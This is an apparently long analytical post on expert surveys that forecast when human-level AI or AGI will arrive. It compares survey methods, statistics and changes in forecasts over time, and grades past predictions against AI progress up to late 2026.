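LEAP handled "never" differently, by asking about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two steps. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked what year this would happen, assuming it does.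 The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 figure looks very close to the conference authors' 2047, but it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100. Including that chance, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That happens in about 2057, halfway between the years for 50% and 75%. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of separate questions as if they were one person's views.

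| Figures | Same arithmetic? |
| --- | --- |
| HLMI in 2016, 2022 and 2023 (2061, 2060, 2047) | Yes, apart from the treatment of "never", which hardly matters |
| 2012–13 poll (2040) and the median year named for HLMI in 2023 (2043) | Yes, except that the poll left out "never", but the 2023 definition is stricter |
| 2012–13 poll (2040) and the published HLMI date for 2023 (2047) | No, one is a median of years and the other comes from an averaged curve |
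| HLMI in 2023 (2047) and LEAP (2050) | No, LEAP's year assumes that AGI arrives before 2100 |
| HLMI in 2022 (2060) and the reanalysis (2073) | No, the reanalysis includes FAOL and uses a median curve |

Anyone comparing the 2024 wave's date with the earlier forecast of 2047 needs to check which method produced the newer date, because a switch from the averaged curve to a pooled median could look like a large change of opinion. Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use the new code for later waves. The code is public, so running the same method on both waves' answers would solve the problem.

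### What the confidence band measures

Grace and colleagues' graphs show the averaged curve inside a shaded 95% confidence band. To calculate a band like this, statisticians draw a new random sample from the respondents, in which the same person can appear more than once, and average the curves again. They repeat this many times, and the band covers the middle 95% of the results. The band shows how much the average might have differed with another random set of similar respondents.

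If 1,000 researchers estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2050, and half say 10% and the other half say 90%, the average is 50%. The 95% confidence interval for that average is narrow, about 47.5% to 52.5%, even though no one gave an answer near it.

The band narrows with the square root of the number of answers. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many answers about HLMI as the 2022 survey, so its band would have been about half as wide even if researchers had disagreed just as much.

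The spread of individual answers is a better measure of disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, but the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. Adamczewski's graphs shade the middle half of the individual curves instead of a confidence band. Shading 95% of the curves would have covered almost the whole graph. For the pooled milestone, the middle half runs from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048. That range partly reflects differences in how the questions were worded, so the 4% to 75% range is cleaner evidence of disagreement.

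Some of the surveyors' other charts show a bar for each milestone, running from the year the averaged curve reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. A long bar can mean that each researcher is unsure, or that each is fairly sure but they disagree. Unlike the confidence band, these bars don't shrink just because more people reply.

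## Separate changed beliefs from changed surveys

Few pairs of surveys since 1972 pass all three checks, on the question, the people and the arithmetic.

| Pair | Question | People | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 poll and 2012–13 poll | Different | Different | Different |
| AGI conferences, 2009 and 2012 | Different | Similar | Same |
| 2012–13 poll and 2016 conference authors | Stricter in 2016 | Different | Different |
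| 2016 authors and new authors in 2019 | Easier in 2019 | Same rule, new names | Same after reanalysis |
| **2016 authors questioned again in 2019** | Same | Same individuals | Same |
| **Conference authors, 2016 and 2022** | Same | Same rule, mostly new names | Same |
| **Conference authors, 2022 and 2023** | Same | Four venues added, with little effect | Same |
| **LEAP, 2025 and 2026, on AI's impact** | Same | Same individuals | Same |
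| 2023 authors and LEAP in 2026, on timing | Different | Different | Different |

The pairs in bold can be compared. No comparison within the 1972–2012 series is valid, and its figures can support opposite conclusions. The median respondent in Michie's 1972 survey chose 50 years, or 2022, and the median in 2012–13 was 2040. The date moved 18 years later, while the wait shrank from 50 years to about 28. These medians aren't comparable because Michie's respondents chose a number of years without a probability, and 42% of the replies in 2012–13 came from AGI conferences.

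The same problem affects a trend that Zhang and colleagues describe in their review of 19 surveys. Most of the group forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but from 2016 onward they moved later, mostly to between 2040 and 2070. At the same time, the largest surveys switched to conference authors and a stricter milestone, and began asking half their respondents the fixed-years question, which produces later dates. These changes could have created the trend without anyone becoming more sceptical.

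### The 2019 survey

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. A technical error left questions out of some questionnaires, so they sent corrected ones in March 2020. Of the 524 people who replied, 214 gave no forecasts and 14 gave unusable ones, which left 296 with usable forecasts.

The easier milestone covers more than 90% of economically relevant tasks and takes its list of tasks from O*NET, a database of the tasks in current occupations. This makes it easier to check than "every task". The machines also don't have to be cheaper than people.

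They also combined the answers in a new way. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, as the 2016 team had, then built the group's curve from the median shape and the median scale, each taken separately. Suppose three people's curves have shapes of 1, 2 and 4 and scales of 60, 10 and 20, so that they reach 50% after 42, 17 and 73 years. The group's curve would have a shape of 2 and a scale of 20, a combination that none of the three has, and would reach 50% after 34 years.

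Zhang and colleagues chose this method because earlier research had found it more accurate and because extreme answers affect it less. It also gives a much lower chance of early arrival. From the 2016 survey's answers, it gives HLMI a 2% chance by 2025, compared with 10% from the 2016 team's averaged curve.

With both surveys treated this way, the new respondents' curve nearly matched the 2016 one. It reached 10% in 2034, 50% in 2060 and 90% in 2107, compared with 2032, 2058 and 2106 for the 2016 respondents. To test the difference, the team shuffled the answers between the two surveys many times, and about 60% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large. They concluded that researchers' forecasts were stable, although the easier milestone may have hidden a move to later dates.

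The returning respondents are better evidence because they answered the 2016 question again. Of the 352 people who responded in 2016, 84 replied to the later survey, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts.

| The 49 returning respondents | 2016 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% year, group curve | 2037 | 2042 |
| 50% year, group curve | 2062 | 2076 |
| 90% year, group curve | 2105 | 2134 |
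| Median wait for a 50% chance (27 people who named years) | 47 years | 40 years |
| Median chance within 40 years (22 people who named probabilities) | 22% | 10% |

The group's estimated wait for a 50% chance of HLMI rose from 46 years to 57, but the bottom two rows show changes in different directions. People who named years moved their median date slightly earlier, from 2063 to 2059, though a test on all their answers found no reliable change. Those who named probabilities became clearly more sceptical, and their median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell by more than half, even though that period ended three years later in the second survey.

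The p-value for that second group was 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 3% of the time. With two groups, chance would produce such a result in at least one about 5% of the time. The test on all 49 people gave a p-value of 0.10. Together, these results are weak evidence that some researchers moved their dates later between 2016 and 2019, and no evidence that they came to expect human-level AI sooner.

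The newly surveyed authors seemed more optimistic about particular tasks, giving earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18. The forecast year for a 50% chance of an AI-written novel making the *New York Times* bestseller list, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues argued that the earlier dates must reflect changed beliefs because their question was harder. It asked when someone would have achieved the task and made it public, while the 2016 team had asked when a leading lab could do it.

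That doesn't necessarily follow, because the survey changed too. The fixed-years question asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in 2016, but 1, 5 and 10 years ahead in 2019. If people start with a small probability for the nearest period and work up, shorter periods will produce earlier dates. Each task also had only about 37 forecasts, and two statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the forecasts as a whole had shifted. Even a real shift in the task forecasts would be weak evidence of changed beliefs about human-level AI, because a person's date for a task didn't predict their date for human-level AI.

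The 2019 respondents also seemed less worried about the outcome. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in each of the other three surveys. On a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), their overall expectation was 0.59, compared with 0.52 in 2016, but that difference could easily be chance.

### How much movement would time alone produce?

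The conference-author surveys allow an estimate of how much later the 50% year should move just because time has passed without human-level AI.

In the 2016 forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, or roughly 7% by 2022 if the chance rose evenly. After six years without HLMI, 93% of the probability remained, half of which is about 47%. The new 50% year is therefore the year the old curve reached about 53%. The curve rose by about 1.1 percentage points a year, so it reached 53% about three years after it reached 50%, in 2064. The table applies the same calculation to each pair of waves. The results are approximate because the calculation treats the averaged curve as one person's view.

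| | 50% year | Years ahead | 50% year if only time had passed | Change beyond that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, 2016 to 2022 | 2061 to 2060 | 45 to 38 | 2064 | 4 years earlier |
| FAOL, 2016 to 2022 | 2138 to 2164 | 122 to 142 | 2142 | 22 years later |
| HLMI, 2022 to 2023 | 2060 to 2047 | 38 to 24 | 2061 | 14 years earlier |
| FAOL, 2022 to 2023 | 2164 to 2116 | 142 to 93 | 2165 | 49 years earlier |

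(With the rounded 2016 date of 2136, the FAOL forecast moved 28 years later by 2022 instead of 26.)

### From 2016 to 2022

Over these six years, the forecast date for HLMI moved slightly earlier and the date for FAOL moved much later. Of the four occupations in the questionnaire, surgeon, retail salesperson and truck driver have later dates in the two recent surveys than in 2016, while AI researcher has an earlier one. Grace and colleagues found that the forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had moved later and the other three had moved earlier.

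The tasks were not equally likely to move either way, because nobody in 2022 could name a date before 2022. If they had been, a split as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. In 2016, respondents gave an even chance that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by about the middle of 2020. Anyone who answered the same question in 2022 had to give a later date, even if they thought AI could already do it, because the lowest possible answer was "zero years".

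Predicted dates for some more distant tasks may have moved later for a similar reason. A researcher who thinks a task is "about ten years away" and still thinks so six years later has moved the date by six years, perhaps without noticing. This is a change of belief, but a passive one, unlike becoming more pessimistic after seeing new evidence.

The predicted date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved furthest, but it rests on few answers and was unstable. Respondents put FAOL 2.7 times as far away as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2016 and 3.7 times as far in 2022, although the definitions of both stayed the same. The results from 2016 to 2022 are best read as showing no clear change in either direction.

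### From 2022 to 2023

Over the next fourteen months, nearly all the forecasts moved earlier, including those for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations. The HLMI forecast moved by 13 years and the FAOL forecast by 48, but the proportional changes were almost the same. The expected wait fell by 37% for HLMI and 35% for FAOL. In 2023 the forecasts put FAOL 3.9 times as far away as HLMI, close to the 2022 ratio.

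Respondents therefore seem to have shortened their expected waits for both milestones by about a third. The two wordings gave dates 69 years apart in 2023, a larger difference than either shift, so nobody should trust 2047 or 2116 to within a decade or two. That gap doesn't rule out a real shift between surveys that used the same wording, especially one that is proportionally similar under both.

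Grace and colleagues tested both shifts with Yuen's test, which compares averages after leaving out the most extreme answers at each end. The test suits data in which a few people give waits of thousands of years. The p-value was 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for FAOL, so differences this large would rarely arise by chance if the groups sampled had the same average wait.

The tests cover only the people who answered the fixed-probabilities question, about half of each sample. They also account only for chance differences between samples. If people who expected early dates had become more willing to reply, Yuen's test couldn't distinguish that from a change in beliefs.

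The 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved much less, by an average of 1.0 year. Dates came earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. Tossing 32 coins would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. The average is stronger evidence than the count. Grace and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.18 years, although the spread they report across the 32 tasks would ordinarily imply about 0.35. Even with the larger figure, the average shift is nearly three times its standard error.

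A shift of one year is small compared with 13 years, but the tasks had less room to move. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years. If a task was nine years away in 2022 and its forecast date moved one year earlier, it was about seven years away by October 2023, because more than a year had also passed. That shortens the wait by about a quarter, fairly close to the one-third reduction for the larger milestones.

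The earlier checks allow a rough budget for the 13-year change in HLMI.

| Possible cause other than changed opinions | Years it could explain |
| --- | --- |
| Four added venues | About a quarter of a year |
| More respondents with first degrees from Asia | Up to 3, if the whole change since 2016 came after 2022 |
| Changes to code and data cleaning | About 1 |
| Different handling of "never" | Almost none |
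| Changes to the order of the questions | Unknown |
| A change in which researchers chose to reply | Possibly most of the 13 |

Even if differences in venues, regions and data cleaning all pushed the date in the same direction, together they would account for a little over four years of the shift, leaving about nine unexplained. Question order is unlikely to explain much of the remainder, since HLMI came early in the 2022 questionnaire, but nobody has tested it.

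Non-response bias is the most serious alternative to a real change in opinion. In the invented example with 1,000 researchers, a bias that appeared only in the second survey moved the median by 11 years. ChatGPT's release might have made enthusiasts more likely to answer, but it might equally have drawn in researchers who had found the subject too speculative. A bias large enough to produce most of the 2023 shift would also have had to appear within fourteen months. A real change in opinion across the field more likely explains most of the nine years, though the surveys can't prove it.

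The team could find out whether individuals changed their minds by resurveying the 738 people who answered in 2022, as Zhang and colleagues did with the 2016 respondents.

### The LEAP panel's repeated question

The Forecasting Research Institute started the LEAP panel in June 2025 and planned to survey it every month for three years, repeating many of the questions. At launch the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

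- 119 worked on AI policy
- 76 were computer scientists, just over half of them professors
- 76 worked in the AI industry, 20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
- 68 were economists.

More than half of LEAP's "experts" are therefore policy specialists or economists, while the conference-author surveys covered only people who publish AI research. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the institute compared the expert groups' forecasts in pairs, question by question, and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. But these comparisons come from the first three waves, which covered subjects such as drug discovery and electricity use, and experts who agree on those might still disagree about AGI.

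The panel has twice answered a question that uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Members divide 100% among the levels that AI might reach by 2040, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculates each person's average level. Members first answered in the summer of 2025. Their second answers, given from 20 April to 11 May 2026, appear in the institute's post on the panel's eighth wave.

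| Average expected level by 2040 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. Of the rest, about 40 moved up and 29 moved down. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly a quarter of the time, so these larger moves show little sign of a trend.

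The trend is clearer in the level each person considered most likely. The share of matched experts who chose level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7, which includes credit cards, to level 8 by 2026.

This is the cleanest comparison in the record. The same people answered the same question in both surveys, and because the question names a calendar year, the date they were forecasting for didn't change. The main weakness is dropouts. If everyone on the panel at launch received both surveys, about a third of the experts and superforecasters missed at least one. The institute's post doesn't compare them with those who stayed.

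The question is also about impact, so the rise can't be translated into a date. A member who now expects human-level AI in 2038 instead of 2045 should raise the rating for 2040. So should someone who hasn't changed the date but now thinks today's systems will spread further through the economy.

### Why 2050 is not a retreat from 2047

In the same wave, the median LEAP expert gave 2050 for AGI, three years later than the conference authors' 2047. The two figures differ in almost every respect that can affect a forecast date, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become slightly more cautious since 2023.

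| | Conference authors, 2023 | LEAP experts, 2026 | Likely effect on LEAP's year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work covered | Every task | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Earlier |
| Cost | Cheaper than people | Up to five times the cost of people | Earlier |
| Chance of no arrival | Included | Left out, since the year assumes AGI before 2100 | Earlier |
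| Test | Machines could do the work | Most panellists agree that a commercial system does it | Later |
| Human standard | Human workers | The 90th-percentile professional | Unclear |
| Respondents | AI researchers | AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and others | Unclear |

Without the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, LEAP's 50% year is roughly 2057, as calculated earlier. That estimate depends on the 80% chance the median expert gave to AGI by 2100. A 90% chance would move it to 2053, and a 70% chance would move it to 2063.

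LEAP's experts gave a later date than the conference authors for what looks like an easier milestone, since it doesn't require robots. They may be more cautious, but they were also predicting a vote and may have expected their colleagues to be slow to agree. To show that researchers had moved their predictions later, surveys would need to get a later answer to the same question from the same people, or at least the same kind of people. Nobody has put LEAP's AGI question to the conference authors, or the HLMI question to LEAP's members.

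It is unclear which definition of AGI the panellists saw. The main text of the institute's post uses the 90th-percentile version, but a footnote describes AGI as arriving when a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much higher standard. Panellists probably saw the main-text version, because it is more detailed and the post reports the 80% as an answer to it. If they saw the footnote's version, 2050 refers to a harder milestone.

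Other evidence since 2023 points towards earlier dates. Grace and colleagues note that the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. But its forecasters are mostly not AI researchers and can come and go, so this change doesn't show that AI researchers changed their beliefs.

A narrower LEAP question may be more useful for tracking beliefs. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the institute repeats this question, a shift will be easy to interpret because the outcome doesn't depend on a vote or on what counts as AGI.

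### Beliefs about pace and beliefs about danger

The panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, brought no new AGI date, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to devote the tenth to AI's benefits. But the ninth wave did include a kind of question that could help explain changes in how worried people are. Panellists estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, once assuming slow AI progress to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert's estimate was 2% in the slow case and 10% in the rapid one.

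Suppose an expert holds those views and, for simplicity, considers only those two cases. If the expert's chance of rapid progress rises from 25% to 50%, their overall chance of catastrophe rises from 4% to 6%, even though they think each case is as dangerous as before. A survey that asked only for the overall figure would record growing fear of AI, when the expert had changed their mind only about how fast it will progress.

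The conference-author surveys can't distinguish changed beliefs from a changed group of respondents. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved earlier, while the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell. If respondents, like LEAP's experts, thought faster progress was more dangerous, the earlier date should have raised that probability. Either something else reassured them, or the people who replied in 2023 were already less worried than those who replied in 2022.

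## Checking the forecasts against what happened

A scorer has to take into account how confident a forecaster was. If human-level AI doesn't arrive in 2022, someone who said it would was wrong, but someone who gave it a 10% chance of arriving by then thought it probably wouldn't.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Over many forecasts, a perfect forecaster averages 0, and someone who always says 50% averages 0.25.

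### Dates that have passed

Several groups gave a year by which they thought human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving, and that year has now passed. The fourth column below is based on the assumption that the chance rose evenly between each group's 10% year and its 50% year.

| Forecast | 10% year | 50% year | Implied chance by 2026 | Arrived by December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
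| AGI-09 participants, Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 22% | Depends on the test |
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 2022 | 2040 | 19% | No |
| Kruel's interviewees | 2025 | 2035 | 14% | In mathematics at least |
| Conference authors in 2016, HLMI | 2025 | 2061 | 11% | No |

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an 81% chance that no machine would be able to do most professions by 2026, which is what happened. A sceptic might have given that outcome a 98% chance. The outcome was only 1.2 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by about 55 to 45.

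Four forecasts gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by a year that has now passed. They don't amount to four separate failures, because they concern much the same event, and a delay affects all of them. Passed dates like these are strong evidence of poor forecasting only when they concern many different events.

The 1972 respondents gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. The 27% who chose 20 years or fewer have been wrong since 1992 at the latest, and the 32% who chose up to 50 years have been wrong since 2022. The 42% who chose more than 50 years could still be right. The 50-year answer has missed by four years so far, which is a small error for a 50-year forecast, though it will grow each year.

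### The 2016 tasks

The conference-author surveys also asked about dozens of narrower tasks, which gives enough separate events to grade the forecasts fairly. Levermore (2023) graded 32 of these tasks from the 2016 survey, using the answers of respondents who named years. Under the survey's definition, a task was feasible if a leading lab could do it in less than a year, so Levermore counted a task as feasible by early 2022, five and a half years after the survey, if someone had publicly done it by February 2023.

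By then, 28 of the 32 tasks had passed the year by which researchers gave them a 10% chance of being achieved. Ten tasks had been achieved. If none of the 28 had been, that would have been good evidence against the forecasts, because the chance of that outcome was at most about 5% (0.9^28) if the forecasts were sound and the tasks independent.

| Median chance given for early 2022 | Tasks | Arrived |
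| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. When Levermore made every predicted wait 1.5 times longer or shorter, the score worsened to about 0.27 and 0.29 respectively, so the researchers had the overall pace roughly right.

They did less well at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would arrive, and so gave every task a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore found some skill in the forecasts because shuffling them among the tasks gave a worse score, 0.31. But that was a single random shuffle, and confident forecasts attached to the wrong tasks always score worse than a flat 31%.

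Alexander graded the same answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and reached a similar verdict, finding that AI had managed six tasks earlier than the median forecast and six later. Alexander thought AI had managed the high-school history essay in 2023, the year forecast, while Levermore thought it hadn't by February 2023.

### Eight tasks across the surveys

The forecast years below for the 2016 and 2022 surveys are the median answers that Alexander lists. Those for the 2023 survey come from Grace and colleagues, who averaged all respondents' curves.

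| Task | 2016 | 2022 | Later waves | Done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | | 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after as many practice games as they have played | 2024–25 | 2032 | | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | | 2026 at the latest |
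| Devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Before 2047 (2023) | Proofs by October 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | Not asked | After 2047 (2023), about 2054 (2024) | September 2026 |
| Build a payment site from scratch | Not asked | Not asked | 2028 or earlier (2023) | Probably by 2026 |

Alexander dated the first three achievements and judged that the Go task had still not been achieved in 2023. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten champions years earlier, but it had played perhaps a hundred million games against itself, while a top professional plays about 50,000 in a lifetime. The task tests how efficiently a machine learns, and a lab that already has a champion program has little reason to attempt it.

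The dates for mathematics come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The Putnam is an undergraduate contest whose problems have known solutions, so AI that settles open research problems has passed that standard too. The payment site is the least certain entry. Todd reports that by April 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. A payment site would take most developers longer than that, but the survey asked only whether a leading lab could manage it within a year.

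The change in arithmetic explains why the theorem forecast appears to move from 2037 to the 2040s between 2022 and 2023. When Grace and colleagues compared the years that people named in each survey, the answers for this task differed by less than a tenth of a year.

### Mathematics in 2026

The biggest misses were in mathematics. According to Todd, conference authors in the 2024 wave gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

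By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is about how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

Such a solution came before HLMI, although in 2023 the conference authors had forecast that it would come later. Their forecast was defensible, since a machine could outdo people at everything and still fail at a problem that no person had solved.

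LEAP's panellists did better, though not well. In August and September 2025, the median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Panellists with high estimates often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one and might need a year or a year and a half. Solving one took about 20 months, and a rival did it first. Many panellists with low estimates pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so the 10% partly reflected this waiting period.

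An event given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't discredit the panel. Similarly, Müller and Bostrom's respondents aren't discredited just because the year by which they gave human-level AI a 10% chance has passed.

### Forecasting things that had already happened

Respondents to the 2022 survey predicted future dates for some tasks that AI had already done. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series champion. Three judges agreed that this met the poker milestone, but the median respondent in 2022 expected it in 2027. Alexander dates AI's ability to write simple Python algorithms and to sort unfamiliar images into groups to 2021, but respondents expected both in 2025.

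Respondents may have suspected a trick, because the form asked how many years a task would take, and someone who believed it was already done might assume they had misread the question. A few people did answer zero, though. Alexander tested this explanation with five tasks that ChatGPT was the first to accomplish, less than four months after the survey closed. No one could have thought these were already done, but the median estimates were still between four and ten years. The correct answer for these tasks was also zero under the survey's definition, because a lab that did them within four months could evidently do them in less than a year.

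Alexander counted nine tasks that were done by early 2023, all ahead of the 2022 median forecast. For eight of them, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of arrival so soon. Some respondents may have had a stricter standard than the judges. Beating professionals isn't the same as winning a tournament, and the Python question asked for code that was concise, efficient and easy to read. Stricter standards could explain a disagreement over one or two tasks, but hardly over eight.

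Alexander's explanation is that people answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable. They give about three years for a task that sounds easy, five to ten for a middling one, and about fifty for a hard one, whatever year it is. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for the median task moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to fixed dates, and it would have moved six years if they had kept giving the same number of years. The habit didn't hurt accuracy in 2016, when the middling tasks really were five to ten years off, but by 2022 AI had done several of them or was about to.

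Between the two surveys, the Putnam date moved 24 years earlier, the theorem date 29 and the bestselling novel date 14, so not every answer was a reflex. Respondents had noticed that something was changing in mathematics and writing. But they don't seem to have checked what existing systems could do, and each person saw only a few tasks, probably outside their specialty. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to achieve tasks and the order in which it did. The task they expected soonest was beating the best players of Angry Birds, which AI still hadn't done when Alexander wrote.

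A forecast date that moves earlier between surveys is better evidence that researchers changed their minds than one that moves later, because it goes against the habit of pushing dates back.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

More recent forecasters have predicted scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI. These scores are easier to judge than whether an AI has written "a good essay". *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI helped score the survey.

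| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Security contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
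| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks remarkably accurate, but OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The model scored 24%, already above the median forecast made before the announcement, so people who answered later had a much easier question.

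The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Its $4.7 billion starting figure was partly out of date. Epoch AI calculated that people who expected revenue to triple would have forecast about $19 billion if they had started from a better figure, $6.4 billion. The rest of the error came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse on these questions than people who expected it later, but chance could easily explain the difference. Epoch AI suggests one reason the gap was small is that two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers. The sample also made a difference hard to find, because 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, leaving few with very long timelines.

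### LEAP and Todd's comparison

LEAP's experts did worse on a coding benchmark. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached 33%, which took only weeks. A reader pointed out that the set had 15 problems, so the experts had in effect predicted about two solved problems in 2026 and five by 2030, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a couple of lucky answers can change the score a lot.

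But the panel made the same kind of mistake again. In April and May 2026, it forecast the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3 to 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The evaluation organisation METR added a stronger Anthropic model to its results on 8 May, before the survey closed, and Todd says AI reached three hours in April.

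Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. The superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

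Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The article also grades Todd's own forecasts, made as a LEAP panellist, on FrontierMath and other measures. It reports the misses openly, including a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, when AI had reached 94% by September. The verdict on company leaders is less well supported than the others, because the leaders made their predictions in speeches and interviews, without probabilities, and choosing different remarks could change the grade. Leaders also have some power to make their own forecasts come true.

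Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

Only some of these forecasters were AI researchers:

| Group | AI researchers? | Usual error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conference authors, 2016 | Yes | None in either direction |
| Conference authors, 2022 and 2024 | Yes | Too late |
| AI Digest survey | 73% had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less | Close on benchmarks, too low on revenue |
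| LEAP experts, 2025 | 63 computer scientists and 57 people in the AI industry, out of 277 | Too late |
| Superforecasters | Mostly not | Too late, by more |
| Company leaders | Some | Slightly too early |

### Does this say anything about human-level AI?

Researchers predicted a 30-year wait for one milestone that took less than two years. All the conference authors' graded misses from 2022 onward were also too late, as were most of LEAP's. If these errors on near-term tasks carry over to human-level AI, they are a reason to think 2047 is more likely too late than too early.

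Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, a person's dates for particular tasks didn't predict their date for human-level AI, so being wrong about the tasks doesn't necessarily mean being wrong about human-level AI.

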